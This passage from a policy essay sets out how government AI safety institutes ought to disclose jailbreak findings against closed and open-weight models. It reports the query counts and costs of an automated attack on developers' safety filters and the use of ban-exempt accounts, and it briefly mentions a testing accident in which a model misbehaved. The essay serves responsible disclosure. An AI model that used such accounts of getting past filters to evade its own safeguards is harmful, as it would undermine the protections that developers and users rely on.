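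### Publish the least detail that lets readers act

Buyers need the model's name and a score. Companies that host the model need to know what kinds of requests get past its safeguards. Only the developer, and sometimes another company testing its own filters, needs the attack string. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* would also keep reusable templates, automation code and detailed attack settings out of public releases.

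An institute can still publish a lot within these limits. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* discloses that AISI's automated attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries to develop against Anthropic's filters, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. AISI also disclosed that it had used accounts exempt from bans. Defenders can learn from this that the attack is cheap and that banning accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters would make it much harder.

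Cautious officials may interpret "least detail" as "nothing", which would leave the companies that use the model exposed. Even leaving out a system's name can do this. The Star carried a New York Times story in which AISI's testers got an AI system to explain how to make something lethal, and the newspaper agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons. This presumably stopped some readers from trying it themselves, but it also meant that a school or company using the system couldn't learn that the story was about its own supplier.

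The rule should set a minimum as well as a maximum for what a report discloses. Every report should give the model and version, the dates of the tests, whether a fix exists, and what users can do. If naming a closed model before it is fixed would send attackers to it, the institute can wait, but only until the deadline.

Withholding the evidence also makes a finding hard to check. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* proposes that testers keep their settings, timestamps, outputs and scoring records in secure storage and show them to authorised reviewers. AISI would be competent to review CAISI's reports on Chinese models, but Beijing would not trust it. An institute from a country that depends less on Washington might persuade more people, if CAISI were willing to show it a working jailbreak.

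### Use the same tests and threshold for domestic and foreign models

An evaluator should set a threshold for publishing results in advance and apply it regardless of the developer's nationality. For example, it could publish every universal jailbreak that scores above a certain level on one of the new severity scales. This would make it much harder to publish foreign failures while withholding domestic ones.

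AISI has not been consistent about naming the models it tests. In its first results, in 2024, it identified five models from "major labs" only by color, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). It also withheld names when it compared safeguards in December 2025, but seven months later it named Kimi K3 when it reported that model's weak safeguards. AISI may have had a good reason, such as the approaching release of the weights, but readers could have seen the reason if AISI had published a threshold for naming models.

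Supporters of stricter treatment for Chinese models argue that equal rules ignore real differences in trust. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it anyway because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund its removal. Chinese AI companies also publish very few safety results, as the SemiAnalysis count reported by China Economic Review showed.

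These are good reasons to test more Chinese models, and sooner. In 2024 AISI said it chose models by their estimated risk, using signs such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. An evaluator could add the lack of published safety results to that list, which would cover many Chinese models without singling out China. But distrust of a company doesn't change how often its model refuses a harmful request, so it shouldn't change the threshold for publishing the result. Governments can publish their reasons for distrust separately. The committees' own example suggests that such warnings don't always work, since the carriers were warned and still bought the equipment.

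A state evaluator can treat countries equally without treating every model identically. It should embargo jailbreak reports on closed models but mostly not on released open-weight models, so OpenAI's gpt-oss would get the same treatment as DeepSeek's models.

### Keep ministers' statements out of the technical report

Ministers tend to claim more than the tests measured. When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Computer Weekly that it "shows how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI". AISI had measured how models behave, not the UK's commitment to responsible development.

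The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was better in this respect. It contains no quotation from a politician, and Howard Lutnick put his comment, that the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", in a social media post of his own. Readers could take the findings without the celebration. (The comment was also accurate.)

Ministers are accountable to the public in a way that testers aren't, and they have every right to explain what a finding means for policy. Reporters will quote them wherever they speak. Keeping the finding separate from the minister's comments doesn't prevent any of this, but it lets readers compare the two. It would work better if the institute's director could publicly correct a minister who got a result wrong. Such a correction is least likely at CAISI, where readers have needed it most, because its director works for the commerce secretary.

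Separation also doesn't help if officials can block the report's publication. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. An institute under such an order could still announce how many evaluations it had finished and how many it had withheld, without revealing anything about any model.

### Publish the developer's reply

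CAISI already does part of this. Each summary table in its GLM-5.2 report has a row for the developer's own results. CAISI printed Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability fell roughly between two of Anthropic's newer models, then commented that GLM-5.2 had done significantly worse than an older Anthropic model on a private test. In the tables on safeguards and hijacking, CAISI wrote that the developer had reported no results. Adding a row for Z.ai's response to the findings would take a few lines.

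Some developers would use those lines to mislead. After DeepSeek argued that a jailbreak wasn't a vulnerability, CERT/CC's table listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected". An evaluator can avoid this by keeping its own finding in the table and printing the reply beside it with a short comment. It should set a word limit and a deadline, remove anything that would help an attacker, and otherwise print the reply unedited. If the developer doesn't reply, the evaluator should say so and report how and when it tried to make contact. Had CAISI done this in its reports on Chinese models, readers would know whether anyone wrote to the developers.

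AISI left it to OpenAI to describe the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. When a developer reports an institute's findings, the institute should publish a paragraph confirming them, stating how many rounds of testing it ran and its view of the final version.

### Correct and update reports

The web page for UK AISI and CAISI's Kimi K3 assessment is marked "Updated August 12, 2026" but doesn't explain what changed. It still describes the release of the weights as planned for 27 July. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released them. This matters to anyone using the page to judge the risk, because outside companies can now run the model on their own machines.

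UK AISI has been more careful in reporting its own mistakes. Its first account of the July testing accident warned that its analysis was ongoing and presented "a mixed picture". On 1 October it published a post about the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published another about why the model had misbehaved. Nobody published similar follow-ups for GPT-5.5, and its users never learned whether the fix had worked.

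Retesting takes staff time, and CAISI has few staff. Developers also change closed models so often that a report could need revising every month. An institute could limit its promise to, say, one retest within 90 days of publication and a line at the top of each report giving the date of the last test. That date is useful to a buyer even if it is months old. An update confirming that a jailbreak still works might renew attackers' interest, but it gives them little help if it leaves out the jailbreak string.

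### Four cases

Together, the rules lead to these decisions. The number of days in each case is a judgement, and an institute could defend somewhat different numbers.

| Model | What the developer gets | Who else hears privately | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, cooperative foreign developer | The full jailbreak on day one; 45 days | Other developers whose models it affects | After a retest, or on day 45: the model's name, the jailbreak's existence, whether the fix held |
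| Closed, developer doesn't answer | The same, sent by several routes; the 45 days still run | CERT/CC, other affected developers, cloud companies that offer the model | On day 45: the model's name, the jailbreak's existence, the lack of a reply |
| Open-weight, days before release | The full jailbreak at once, with a request to delay | Companies that plan to host it | Before the weights come out: a preliminary score and the kind of request that gets through |
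| Open-weight, already released, public jailbreak | Which jailbreak works, on day one; no embargo for a fix | Large hosting companies, a week ahead | After that week: the compliance rate and advice, without the jailbreak's name |

#### A closed model from a cooperative foreign developer

Suppose AISI finds a universal jailbreak in an American company's unreleased model on 1 March. It sends the company everything that day and sets a deadline of 15 April. On 20 March the company returns a repaired version, and AISI's testers try the original jailbreak and variants of it. If the repair holds, AISI can publish at once; otherwise, the company has until 15 April to try again.

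The hard case is when the company launches the model on 25 March, before AISI has finished checking. This is quite likely, because AISI may get a model only shortly before its launch. The June executive order asks developers to share certain models with the American government up to 30 days before other partners, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. AISI should announce on launch day that it found a jailbreak and hasn't verified the fix. Attackers would learn very little from this, because AISI has broken every system it has tested.

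Some people would wait until 15 April anyway, because the company cooperated in good faith and an early announcement might make it less willing to cooperate again. They would have a stronger case if the model were unusually dangerous and had a reputation for being hard to break. People could also disagree about whether AISI should tell the American government at the same time as the company. American officials might help protect likely targets, or they might react as they did to Fable 5.

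#### A closed model whose developer does not answer

Here the institute should try to reach the company through its security address, a named executive and CERT/CC, and keep a record of each attempt. If the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the institute can ask the forum to pass on a message. The forum is an industry body that has brokered an agreement to share such information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

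A developer may stay silent deliberately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could later help someone sue them for negligence. A dated government notice weakens that incentive because it creates a record whether or not the developer replies.

When the institute publishes on day 45, it should name the model but leave out which dangerous subject the jailbreak helps with. Naming the model does tell attackers that a closed model has a working jailbreak that nobody is fixing. But "This model has an unrepaired universal jailbreak" is enough for a buyer, and it doesn't tell an attacker interested in chemical weapons whether the model would help. Withholding the name and privately telling only the largest customers would leave small customers uninformed, and would protect a company that ignores warnings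 from embarrassment more than one that answers them. If the jailbreak gave catastrophic help that no other model would, even naming the model might reveal too much, and it would be reasonable to withhold the name for longer.

All of this applies equally to an American company that ignores CAISI.

#### An open-weight model days before release

If an institute confirms a jailbreak on a Thursday and the weights are due out on Monday, as was roughly the case with Kimi K3, it should write to the developer that day and ask for a delay. Such a request has become more realistic. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that DeepSeek has published a risk policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, restricted some abilities in the public version of its new model,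 M4, and will offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible. Still, a company with a written release policy probably has someone responsible for reading warnings.

If the developer agrees to wait, the institute should hold its report until shortly before the new date. Some people would still publish on Sunday, because the model is already in use through the developer's service. If the developer refuses or doesn't reply, the institute should publish before Monday so that hosting companies can prepare filters.

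A few days of testing can produce mistakes, and a false alarm just before a launch could cost the developer a lot of business. If an American agency raised the alarm about a Chinese model, many people in China would see it as sabotage. An evaluator that had treated an American open-weight model the same way could more easily deny this. The 72-hour assessments that CNAS wants would carry the same risk. In that time, an evaluator might be able to publish a preliminary report on what the model can do, then release its findings on safeguards once the developer has had a chance to respond.

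#### A released open-weight model with a public jailbreak

An embargo for the developer's benefit has no purpose here, because the weights and the jailbreak are both already available. The institute should still tell the developer, so it can protect its own service and its next model. The institute should also give large hosting companies the jailbreak's name and a week to test their filters against it. It should then publish the model's name, the compliance rate, and advice to add filters or choose another model.

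People who favour full disclosure would also publish the jailbreak's name. They would argue that attackers can find it anyway, while a small start-up hosting the model will never be on an institute's private list. This is a fair point, especially when the jailbreak is well known. If it is the first result in a search for the model, withholding the name protects almost nobody. But if it is one of hundreds of posts on a forum, and the institute has spent weeks finding out which of them works, publishing the name would give that work to every attacker. The start-up could instead ask the institute for the name, provided that someone there has time to check who is asking.
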